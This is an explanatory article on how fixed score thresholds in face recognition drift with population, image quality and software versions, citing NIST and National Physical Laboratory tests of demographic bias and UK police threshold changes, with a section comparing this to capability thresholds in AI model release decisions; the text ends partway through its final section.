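# Whether fixed score thresholds stay valid over time, in biometric systems and in decisions to release AI models

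## What a score threshold is and how its meaning can change

A score threshold is a fixed number used to turn a measurement into a decision. A border gate opens when software gives a high enough score to the similarity between a traveller's face and passport photograph. A company releases an AI model when the model scores low enough on tests of dangerous abilities. In each case, somebody chose the threshold using the evidence then available, with the goal of letting few impostors through the gate or of not releasing a model that could help a novice build a weapon. The number may then stay unchanged in a configuration file or policy document for years while the travellers, cameras, tests and software change, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it still meets that goal.

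Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing evaluation of algorithms that companies and universities submit, and its reports use much of the field's vocabulary.

### From photograph to score

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how face recognition usually works. A detector finds the face in an image. A feature extractor, typically a neural network that the developer trained on photographs labelled by identity, converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on whose face it is. The system stores this vector as a template. The same extractor makes a second template from a new photograph, and a comparator compares the two templates and returns a similarity score, the algorithm's measure of how alike the faces in the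 two photographs are.

The developer decides how the comparator works. The face recognition software project InsightFace recommends cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors *a* and *b*:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Templates that point the same way score 1, and templates at right angles score 0. Other developers use other scales. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) lists ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000. None of these scores is a probability that two photographs show the same person.

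A comparison of two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, makes the point about scales. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the results from four algorithms. One from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score so high on the same algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, which looks better than 0.4118, but on that algorithm about one pair of strangers in 500 would do as well, and Grother counts it as a failed match. (Iris systems usually report a dissimilarity instead, so there a low number indicates a match and a stricter threshold is a lower one.)

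### The threshold and its two errors

Testers start from pairs whose status they already know. A mated pair is two samples from the same person, and a non-mated pair is two samples from different people. The testers run the algorithm on many pairs of both kinds and count the mistakes at a threshold T:

- False match rate: FMR(T) = non-mated pairs scoring at or above T ÷ all non-mated pairs
- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = mated pairs scoring below T ÷ all mated pairs

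Raising T lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. As long as the scores of mated and non-mated pairs overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, so choosing T is a policy decision. The owner of a locked door wants a high threshold, since a false match lets in an intruder and a false non-match only makes an employee try again. A detective with one photograph and time to look through candidates may set the threshold at zero and have the software return the 50 most similar faces every time.

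To hit a chosen FMR, a tester sorts the non-mated scores and finds the value that only the chosen share of them reach. In the notation of Grother and colleagues,

T = Q(1 − FMR)

where Q is the quantile function of the non-mated scores. For an FMR of 0.1%, T is their 99.9th percentile. The mated scores play no part in this. A threshold chosen this way is a position in the distribution of scores between strangers, and between a particular set of strangers, photographed in a particular way and compared by one version of one algorithm. Choosing it is an act of calibration, which means setting a threshold, or converting scores, so that they correspond to a known error rate or strength of evidence on stated data. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, published curves of FMR against threshold so that anyone deploying an algorithm could read off the value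 for a target rate. They added that the rate varies with ethnicity, age and sex.

An invented example shows how sensitive the FMR is to small changes in the scores. Suppose that non-mated scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A threshold of 0.309 lies 3.09 standard deviations above the mean and gives an FMR of 0.1%. If the mean rises by 0.03, perhaps because the people in the new photographs resemble one another more, the threshold is 2.79 standard deviations above the mean and the FMR is about 0.26%. This shift would be hard to see on a chart of the scores, but it multiplies the false matches by 2.6. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.11 while keeping the mean at 0 has a similar effect, giving an FMR of about 0.25%.

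A shift in scores raises the FMR by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. In the same invented distribution, an FMR of one in a million needs a threshold of about 0.475, and the same shift of 0.03 multiplies the false matches by more than four. Operators can offset the shift by raising the threshold by 0.03, but the system then rejects more genuine users. If mated scores are also normal, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, moving T from 0.309 to 0.339 raises the FNMR from 0.18% to 0.45%.

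Establishing a small error rate also takes many comparisons. The statistical "rule of three" says that if n independent trials produce no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A tester who wants to show that an FMR is below one in a million therefore needs at least three million non-mated comparisons. Grother and colleagues note that the real requirement is somewhat higher, because the same photograph usually appears in many comparisons, so the trials are not independent.

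### Searching a database

The FMR describes a single comparison. A search compares one face with everyone in a database, and two other rates describe its results. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person above the threshold. Grother and colleagues prefer to report misses, 1 − TPIR, because a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial but doubles the misses from 1.5% to 3%.

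The two kinds of false positive are connected. The Cambridge researcher Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, gets from one to the other by asking how often a search produces no false match. Each comparison avoids one with probability 1 − FMR, and all N comparisons must avoid one, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the FMR is much smaller than 1/N, the FPIR is close to N × FMR. With an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is about 1% for a database of 10,000 people and about 63% for a database of a million. Daugman gives the example of a system with an FMR of one in a thousand, which is quite good for controlling entry at a door. Used to search a database, that system makes at least one false match in 18% of searches of 200 people and in 86% of searches of 2,000.

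So a threshold can fail just because the database grows. To keep the FPIR at 1% as a database grows from 10,000 to a million people, the FMR must fall to one in a hundred million. In the invented example above, that means raising T from 0.475 to 0.561, which increases the FNMR from 11% to 35%. In practice, the faster the upper tail of the non-mated scores thins out, the less T has to rise and the less the FNMR increases. For iris codes the tail falls so steeply that, according to *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, tiny threshold adjustments are enough for a database the size of a nation.

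The formula assumes that the N comparisons are independent and that each has the same chance of error. Tulyakov (2011) found much the same assumption in earlier attempts to predict performance on large databases. This assumption is often wrong. Some search algorithms adjust the scores of each search so that the FPIR hardly changes with N. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* calls these "a significant minority", for which the FPIR can be found only by running trial searches.

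The chance of error also differs from one comparison to the next, because people are more easily confused with others of their own sex, age and ancestry. NIST handles this by giving each group in the database its own FMR and multiplying the terms together. In another invented case, a woman has a false match rate of one in 100,000 against members of her own group and one in ten million against everybody else. A search for her in a database of 100,000 people, 10,000 of them from her group, has about a 10% chance of a false positive. With the same algorithm, threshold and database size, the chance is about 59% if 90,000 of the people are from her group.

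### What stays fixed when the number does

An operator who reports using "the same threshold" as last year may mean that the score, the error rate or the expected harm is the same. If the score is the same, T is still 0.309. If the error rate is the same, the FMR is still 0.1%, though the operator may have had to change T to keep it there. Expected harm is the expected number of errors multiplied by the harm each one does, so it depends on facts that comparing photographs can't supply, such as how many impostors try the gate. At an FMR of 0.1%, a gate that 20 impostors try each year lets one through every fifty years on average, while a gate that 20,000 try lets through twenty a year. The harm from each error also varies. NIST's examples range from a casino giving free hospitality to a stranger mistaken for a high-spending gambler to police detaining someone because a camera matched the wrong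 face.

Most biometric systems use a fixed score threshold, usually supplied by the vendor, and cannot adjust it to the person in front of the camera. Much academic work instead fixes the error rate. Grother and colleagues object that when a study resets the threshold for each group of people to compare their false non-match rates at the same false match rate, it conceals the change in false matches that a real system with one threshold would produce.

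The error rates at a fixed threshold change when the population, the input quality, the test conditions, or the software changes.

Population affects the false match rate (FMR) even when the photographs are excellent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes this to higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, which can happen when the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the higher-scoring group. False match rates often differ between groups by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. An overall average can hide these differences. If a tenth of the comparisons in the invented example come from the group with the higher mean, the overall FMR rises only from 0.1% to about 0.12%, while the FMR for that group is 0.26%. Apple advertises an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID on its phones, but says a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who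 look alike and children under 13.

Poor images mostly lower the scores of mated pairs. Ngan (2021) illustrates this with eight mediocre photographs, each compared with a pristine portrait of the same person at a threshold of 2.0. Five match, with scores from 2.27 to 3.00, and three fail, at 1.38, 1.89 and 1.90. Image-quality software only partly predicts these failures: a photograph with a quality value of 22 matches, while one rated 48 does not. Bad images can also create false matches. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution within which an algorithm works as expected, and shows that strangers' faces score high against each other once the image shrinks to 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head away from the camera raises both the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR).

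New software can change the scale of the scores. Sometimes the change is slight, but a system's owner cannot count on that. Grother and Ngan tested two algorithms that the developer Dermalog had submitted together, and an FMR of 0.1% required a threshold of 78.021 on one and 78.171 on the other. InsightFace gives typical thresholds of 0.30 to 0.45 for its own models at FMRs between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and tells users never to reuse one version's threshold with the next. Refusing to update is a poor solution because newer algorithms make far fewer errors, and Grother lists continued use of old ones as a separate risk.

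The repair also depends on the cause. After a software update, the owner can rerun the old test pairs and set a new threshold from the results. If the population changes, the owner needs new test pairs from that population. The owner can then either set a new threshold or convert each score to its distance from the new non-mated mean, in standard deviations, and keep the same threshold on that scale. In the invented example, a threshold of 3.09 on that scale gives a false match rate of 0.1% both before and after the shift. If the photographs are poor, a higher threshold reduces false matches but rejects still more genuine users, and a better camera may help more than any recalibration.

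### Release gates for AI models

A release gate is a rule that makes the release of an AI model, or the safeguards it needs, depend on an assessment result. Developers mostly set these rules themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, that sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that twelve had done so by December 2025. Lawmakers and regulators have since started to expect thresholds but have not specified the values. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

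Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, usually described in words, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing something compared with their chance without it. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, relative to the tools available in 2021.

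Getting from a test score to such a description takes several steps. The developer works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe, and identifies the abilities a model would need for somebody to follow that path. Staff or outside experts then build tests of those abilities, or of easier abilities that stand in for them. They run the model on the tests and try to get its best performance, since a model that does badly because of a clumsy prompt or a missing tool may do well when somebody else uses it. Finally, they compare the results with a score they judged in advance to be worrying, or give them to a panel that makes an overall judgement. METR observes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most of the others do not. Every step is open to dispute, and no quantile function relates the score to the danger.

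The distinction between score, error rate and expected harm also applies to AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and size of harm. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history, so the Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise. It concedes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk and that how people use a system after release can change its effect on society.

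Many gates depend on a rule-out test, in which a low score is taken as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The test uses a task that is easier than the dangerous one. If the dangerous task can't be done without the ability to do the easier one, and the model did its best, then a model that fails the easier task can't do the dangerous one. A high score proves much less, because a model may do the easier task and still be far from able to do the dangerous one. Once every new model does well, the test is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates the systems of interest, and the gate needs other evidence.

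Biometric testers can measure a threshold's error rate because they know, independently of the score, whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues compared about 442,000 photographs with some 441,500 photographs of other people, so they knew the right answer for each of the 195 billion scores beforehand, apart from some mistakes in the records, such as one person appearing under two identities. In AI release decisions, a harmless model can score badly enough to be held back, and a dangerous one can score well enough to be released. To estimate how often a dangerous model would be released, a developer would need a collection of models known to be dangerous on grounds other than the test, and there are few such models or none. Even if the test correctly stopped thirty of them, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of about 10%. That rule also assumes independent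 trials, and successive models from a handful of companies are hardly independent. A border agency that suspects its threshold has drifted can gather new pairs of photographs and measure the false match rate again, whereas an AI developer can rerun the test but still won't know the error rate of its release decisions.

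## One threshold across demographic groups in NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's demographic tests simulate an operator who uses one threshold for everybody. For each algorithm, NIST chooses the threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. It then measures the FMR at that threshold separately by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. Each comparison uses high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, but probably closer to real fraud, since somebody borrowing a passport would look for an owner who resembles them.

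Operators usually apply a threshold that was chosen on a different set of people, and NIST has tested this too. For the mugshot tests in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), NIST took the threshold from a separate experiment and applied it unchanged to about three million non-mated pairs for each combination of sex and race.

The rates can end up very far from the calibration value. These are the figures for innovatrics_011, an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, at its fixed threshold of 30.703735:

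| Both people in the pair | FMR | Multiple of 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20–35, Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1.4 |
| Men aged 20–35, India | 1 in 3,700 | 9 |
| Men aged 20–35, Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 13 |
| Men aged 20–35, Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 21 |
| Men aged 20–35, Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 22 |
| Women aged 20 or under, Kenya | 1 in 200 | 167 |
| Women over 65, Nigeria | 1 in 72 | 463 |

The rates for men come from a chart that Grother presented in June 2026. The rates for women come from NIST's guide to its results, which gives a different rate for the young Polish men, one in 16,000.

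Some algorithms have much smaller differences between groups. Paravision's *A Critical Choice*, a vendor's comparison based on NIST's results, reports that the company's own algorithm had an FMR of 0.00086, or about one in 1,160, in its worst group and no false matches in its best. Among the 25 most accurate algorithms, the next best vendor's worst-group FMR was more than five times Paravision's, and the highest was more than 24 times Paravision's. Even so, Paravision's worst-group FMR is about 29 times the threshold's nominal rate.

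Companies pick the comparison that suits them. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups for its algorithm Idemia-009, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Corsight announced equal rates for Black and white people of each sex. But Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that on NIST's measure, which covers every group, Corsight's highest false match rate for any group was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Across all the algorithms, that multiple ranged from about 6 to over 300. The same multiple for false non-matches was almost always between 1 and 2, so error rates differ between groups mainly in false matches.

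Database searches have the same problem. In its current search test, NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database return somebody. With one algorithm, this rate (the FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women. Part of the gap arises because the database contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, that difference accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and the algorithm accounts for the remaining factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of East European women.

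### Why good photographs still give uneven false matches

In clean portraits, where blur and bad lighting aren't factors, false match rates (FMRs) differ between groups because strangers in some groups receive higher similarity scores. A small increase in scores can raise the FMR a lot. In the 2019 mugshot tests, the algorithm anke_003 had an FMR of one in 10,000 among white men at a threshold of 0.4009, and one in 100,000 at 0.4614. If strangers in another group scored 0.06 higher but with the same spread, their FMR at the stricter threshold would be about ten times that of the white men.

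The displacement probably comes in large part from training. A network trained on few East Asian faces learns less well to tell East Asian people apart, so it tends to place their templates close together. Developers also rarely train their algorithms to equalise false match rates. NIST noted in 2022 that some Chinese algorithms reverse the usual pattern and give higher false match rates in Europe, which supports this explanation. If the faces of some populations were more alike, the direction of the difference would not depend on where the developer worked. Training on too few faces may not fully explain the differences, though, because most leading algorithms also make more false matches among women, the old and the very young.

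In 2019, NIST expected more accurate algorithms to show smaller differences between demographic groups, because they make far fewer errors. This is true of absolute differences. If no group has an FMR above one in 10,000, no two groups' FMRs can differ by more than that, although one can still be a hundred times the other.

When every algorithm's threshold is set to give the same overall FMR, a more accurate algorithm has a lower FNMR but not necessarily fewer false matches. Its false matches fall only if the operator raises the threshold, which adds few false non-matches because the gap between mated and non-mated scores is wider. This may be why the worst-group rates in Paravision's comparison varied so much even though all 25 algorithms were highly accurate.

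### The difference that accuracy curves hide

University researchers found the same shift in MORPH, an older research dataset of police photographs. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four algorithms on 53,231 mugshots of 13,119 people from the dataset. About 80% of the images showed African-American people and the rest showed Caucasian people. Two of the algorithms were commercial products, and the other two, VGG and ResNet, were widely used neural networks.

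On all four, both non-mated and mated scores were higher in the African-American cohort. At a fixed threshold, that cohort therefore had a higher FMR and a lower FNMR.

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, the usual way of comparing accuracy, would not have revealed this. They plot the share of mated pairs that an algorithm accepts, 1 − FNMR, against the FMR, so comparing cohorts at the same FMR means using a separate threshold for each, the practice that Grother and colleagues criticised. At an FMR of one in 10,000, VGG and the older commercial product accepted a larger share of mated pairs for Caucasians, while ResNet and the newer commercial product accepted a larger share for African-Americans. An operator using one threshold for both cohorts would have seen more false matches among African-Americans with every algorithm.

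Two groups can have the same ROC curve but different error rates at the same threshold. Suppose group A has the invented distributions used earlier, and group B's mated and non-mated scores both run 0.03 higher. Their ROC curves are identical because the gap between mated and non-mated scores is the same. At the threshold of 0.309, however, group B's FMR is 2.6 times group A's, and its FNMR is 0.07% instead of 0.18%.

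ResNet came close to this case. Krishnapriya and colleagues estimated that its training data contained five or six Caucasians for every African-American, yet it separated identities about equally well in both cohorts. The means of its mated and non-mated scores were 6.69 standard deviations apart for African-Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians. The imbalance may still have contributed to the shift in scores, which an operator using a fixed threshold would notice but a comparison of separation would miss.

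Krishnapriya and colleagues also checked whether image quality accounted for the differences between the cohorts' score distributions, and concluded that it did not. An automated check found that just over 48% of the African-American images met the international standard for passport photographs, compared with just over 57% of the Caucasian ones. Brightness seemed to be the main reason for the gap. Keeping only the compliant images mostly removed very low mated scores.

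### When the mix of users changes

If groups have different false match rates at one threshold, the overall FMR depends on who uses the system. It is a weighted average:

FMR(overall) = w₁ × FMR₁ + w₂ × FMR₂ + …

Each weight w is a group's share of the non-mated comparisons, and the weights add up to 1.

Take a border gate that runs innovatrics_011 at its NIST threshold, and suppose that every impostor is a man aged 20 to 35 with the passport of another man of that age from his own country. If 95% of the impostors are Polish and 5% Ghanaian, the overall FMR is

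0.95 × 1/24,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,550 ≈ 0.000072

or about one in 13,900. If a new air route changes the mix to half and half, the overall FMR rises to 0.00034, about one in 2,900. The gate now lets through nearly five times as large a share of impostors, although nobody has touched the algorithm or the threshold and neither group's own rate has changed.

A test that pairs strangers at random could miss most of this. In a population that is 95% Polish and 5% Ghanaian, only one random pair in 400 consists of two Ghanaians. Nearly a tenth of the pairs combine a Pole with a Ghanaian, and on Grother's chart such pairs match at most about once in a million comparisons. The overall FMR is therefore about one in 25,000, slightly lower with the Ghanaians included than for Polish men alone. NIST researchers recognised the problem early. *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*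 (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2011) found that measured accuracy differed substantially with the race of the non-matching people.

The number of false positives in a database search depends on who is searched for as well as who is enrolled. NIST gives a toy example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. Comparisons between two different women produce a false match once in 100,000, comparisons between two different men once in ten million, and comparisons between a woman and a man never. Multiplying these rates by the number of comparisons gives about 208 false positives for searches of 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not enrolled, 200 of them from the women. If the next 2,000 searches are for 1,800 women and 200 men who are not enrolled, the total rises to about 362 with the same database.

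### What one calibration does to the strength of evidence

A court usually wants to know how strongly a comparison supports the claim that two images show the same person, which a yes-or-no match can't express. Forensic laboratories therefore increasingly convert the score into a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(score | same person) ÷ P(score | different people)

Suppose 2% of mated pairs and 0.002% of non-mated pairs score between 0.40 and 0.41. A score in that band has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000, because it is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect is the person on camera at 1 to 1,000, the comparison raises them to 1 to 1. But if 0.004% of non-mated pairs in the suspect's own group score in that band, the LR should be 500 and the odds 1 to 2. The laboratory would then have overstated the strength of the evidence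 by a factor of two because it used the wrong comparison population.

The effect is difficult to measure because there is hardly any real CCTV data with known identities and enough people from each group. For *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) instead generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. Geradts rendered them as passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video, and tested eight systems on 689,484 comparisons. Seven systems were open-source and one was a commercial product used in forensic practice.

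For each kind of image, Geradts set one threshold that gave an FMR of 0.1% for all groups combined. On passport photographs the groups hardly differed, which seems to contradict NIST's findings. This is probably because the study discarded synthetic people whose reference portraits were too similar, which removed the lookalikes that cause false matches between portraits. Its threshold was also far looser than NIST's.

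On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average FMR, while European faces had almost no false matches. For Indonesian faces, the commercial system's FMR on video was 2.5 times the average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7).

A generator may produce more uniform faces for some groups than for others, so these ratios could come from the images rather than the recognisers. Geradts therefore repeated the tests on real photographs. On FairFace, a set of labelled faces, the commercial system's FMR was 2.5 times the median across groups for Indian faces and 0.3 times the median for White faces. The highest group's rate was 8.7 times the lowest's.

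To measure the effect on evidence, Geradts converted scores to LRs with logistic regression, once for all groups together and once for each group separately. The difference shows how far the common calibration misstates a group's evidence compared with the average group. On the synthetic images, the common calibration gave an LR about 2.1 times its proper value for Indonesian faces and about 0.4 times its proper value for Northern European faces.

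The following figures are averages over six open-source systems, tested on BFW and RFW, two sets of real faces with known identities. An LR multiple of 2 means that the common calibration doubles the apparent strength of the evidence relative to the average group.

| Group | FMR ÷ average, BFW | LR multiple, BFW | FMR ÷ average, RFW | LR multiple, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 2.4 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
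| Asian | 1.41 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| Black / African | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.3 |
| White / Caucasian | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

In both sets, a single calibration overstates the evidence against Indian suspects and understates it against White suspects. The size of the error is much less certain than its direction. The error is smaller on RFW, whose cleaner images keep mated and non-mated scores well apart, and using a second image generator halved the effect on synthetic faces. Geradts therefore treats the direction of the bias as a property of the recognisers but warns against quoting the synthetic ratios as properties of a system in casework. The usual summary of LR quality does not reveal the error because it pools all the comparisons.

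### Remedies and their costs

The most attractive remedy is a better algorithm, which can reduce false matches in the worst-affected group without rejecting more genuine users. But a buyer cannot infer this benefit from accuracy alone and has to test each new version on each group. In Geradts's study, the newest recogniser performed best on CCTV stills but had the widest spread between groups' likelihood ratios on video.

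Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove the difference. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.309 for group A and 0.339 for group B gives both groups an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 0.18%. But the system would have to know each person's group before making the comparison. A passport gate could read age and sex from the document, but travellers would have to declare their ancestry, or another fallible algorithm would have to estimate it. An impostor would have a reason to claim whichever group had the lowest threshold. The operator would also have to justify requiring a closer match from some travellers because of their ancestry.

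Calibrated likelihood ratios avoid a single cut-off and let a court weigh the score with other evidence. They still depend on a reference population, as Geradts's results show. Calibrating separately for each group again requires labels, and in that study it did not improve the overall quality of the likelihood ratios.

Cohort normalisation, a label-free alternative, compares each questioned image with a fixed set of other faces and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to rescale the image's other scores. On synthetic video, a version that used only the 100 highest scores from the set halved the spread between groups, measured on a logarithmic scale. On real surveillance images, the same version gave 4% to 7% of pairs of images of different people a likelihood ratio (LR) above 1, which wrongly favours the same-person explanation. Plain normalisation, which uses the whole set,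 kept misleading results to 0.5% but narrowed the group differences less. Any such correction needs its own validation. LRs also suit a forensic examiner better than an automatic gate, because the gate must still either open or stay shut.

The simplest remedy is a stricter common threshold. NIST recommends calibrating on the group with the highest false positive rate, so that no other group's rate is higher. This needs no labels, but it rejects more genuine users. In the invented example, raising the common threshold from 0.309 to 0.339 lowers group B's FMR to 0.1%. Group A's FMR falls to 0.035%, below the operator's target, while its FNMR rises to 0.45%. Group B's FNMR rises from 0.07% to 0.18%.

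Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. At a stadium where staff are looking for a few banned people, almost everyone scanned is a bystander who gains from fewer false matches. At a boarding gate, almost everyone is a genuine passenger, and more of them will have to show staff their papers. In a criminal investigation, a missed match may leave an offender unidentified. British police forces, whose search software the National Physical Laboratory tested, raised their threshold and later lowered it.

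## British police face searches: a threshold raised, lowered and replaced

British police use face recognition to identify people in pictures from CCTV, doorbell cameras or social media. An operator compares the picture with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The software lists the most similar faces, and the operator reviews them and sends any convincing match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to weigh it with the other evidence. A threshold shortens the list by removing faces whose similarity scores fall below it.

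The database's algorithm, from the German company Cognitec, dates from an upgrade in 2021. In September 2024 police leaders learned that it was biased, and they raised the threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and a month later the police chiefs reversed the change. This account comes from Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which quotes National Police Chiefs' Council documents. In them, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold reduced the effect of the bias by race, age and sex.

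The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the government released a laboratory test of the algorithm. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

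### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of these volunteers, 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The pictures were custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs like those an officer might take on the street, ordinary camera shots and selfies. Most were sharp, and all were detailed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

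The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs of some 116,000 people. It chose roughly 30,000 photographs for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White), so that no group would be more likely to produce false matches just because it had more photographs in the database. The volunteer's own portrait was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

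With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But with no threshold it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is missing from the database. These are the rates with a threshold:

| Threshold | FPIR | TPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

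Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds less than one correct match per hundred searches but makes false positives twelve times as common. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminates false positives but increases misses from 1.0% to 8.1%. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

The overall rates hide large differences between groups. The laboratory compared the groups' false positives at a threshold of 0.80, which produced enough false positives to analyse, and their correct identifications at 0.90, which produced enough misses.

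| People searched for | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 92.1% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% | 93.9% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 91.4% |

A search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about a hundred times as likely to return somebody as a search for a White woman. The rate was clearly higher for Black women, but the factor of a hundred is uncertain. The FPIR for White volunteers as a whole was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, which is what one would see if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive. If one more White woman had been wrongly matched, the ratio might have been nearer fifty. The rate for Black women is better established,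 at 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so even a cautious estimate is around 5%.

A stricter threshold doesn't make the groups equal either. At 0.90 the algorithm produced no false positives in any group, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. The laboratory found statistically significant differences in the true positive identification rate between Asian, White and Black people at that threshold. But a miss mostly hurts the victim, by leaving an offender unidentified, whereas a false positive can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

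### Who ends up on the list

When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match may lead a detective to contact the stranger whose custody photograph was returned. It does no harm to the person in the search image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also tallied who was wrongly returned, using the top candidate from each search for someone missing from the database.

It did this for several mixes of people searched for. One had equal numbers from each of the six groups, and another followed police arrest figures, in which White men make up 69% and Black women 1%.

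| Mix of people searched for | Threshold | Searches returning someone | Top candidates who are Black women | Top candidates who are White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | None | 100% | 20% | 13% |
| Equal groups | 0.70 | 34% | 37% | 4% |
| As in arrests | None | 100% | 4% | 47% |
| As in arrests | 0.70 | 13% | 9% | 29% |

If the people searched for reflect the mix of people arrested, instead of equal numbers from each group, the share of searches with a false positive falls from 34% to 13%, with the same algorithm, database and threshold. Black women's share of the wrongly returned candidates also falls, from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concluded from examples like these that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. This happens because false matches are mostly between people in the same group, so fewer searches for Black women lead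 to fewer Black women being wrongly returned.

That is true of the lists as a whole, and it matters for anyone setting a threshold, because two forces with different caseloads will get different error rates from the same threshold. But the algorithm's bias still matters. Black women account for 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates at 0.70, while White men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of those candidates. Each search for a Black woman still puts other Black women at much higher risk than a search for a White man puts other White men.

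The table also shows why a threshold can appear to make bias worse. It reduces wrong matches for every group, but most for those already at least risk. With equal groups, a threshold of 0.70 nearly doubles Black women's share of the candidates, even though fewer Black women are wrongly returned. In 100 searches, a Black woman is the wrongly returned top candidate about 20 times with no threshold and about 13 times at 0.70. For White men, the figure drops from 13 to just over one.

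### Why so many results disappeared

The forces based their complaint on the fall from 56% to 14%, a drop of three-quarters. How many leads they actually lost depends on how many of the missing results showed the right person.

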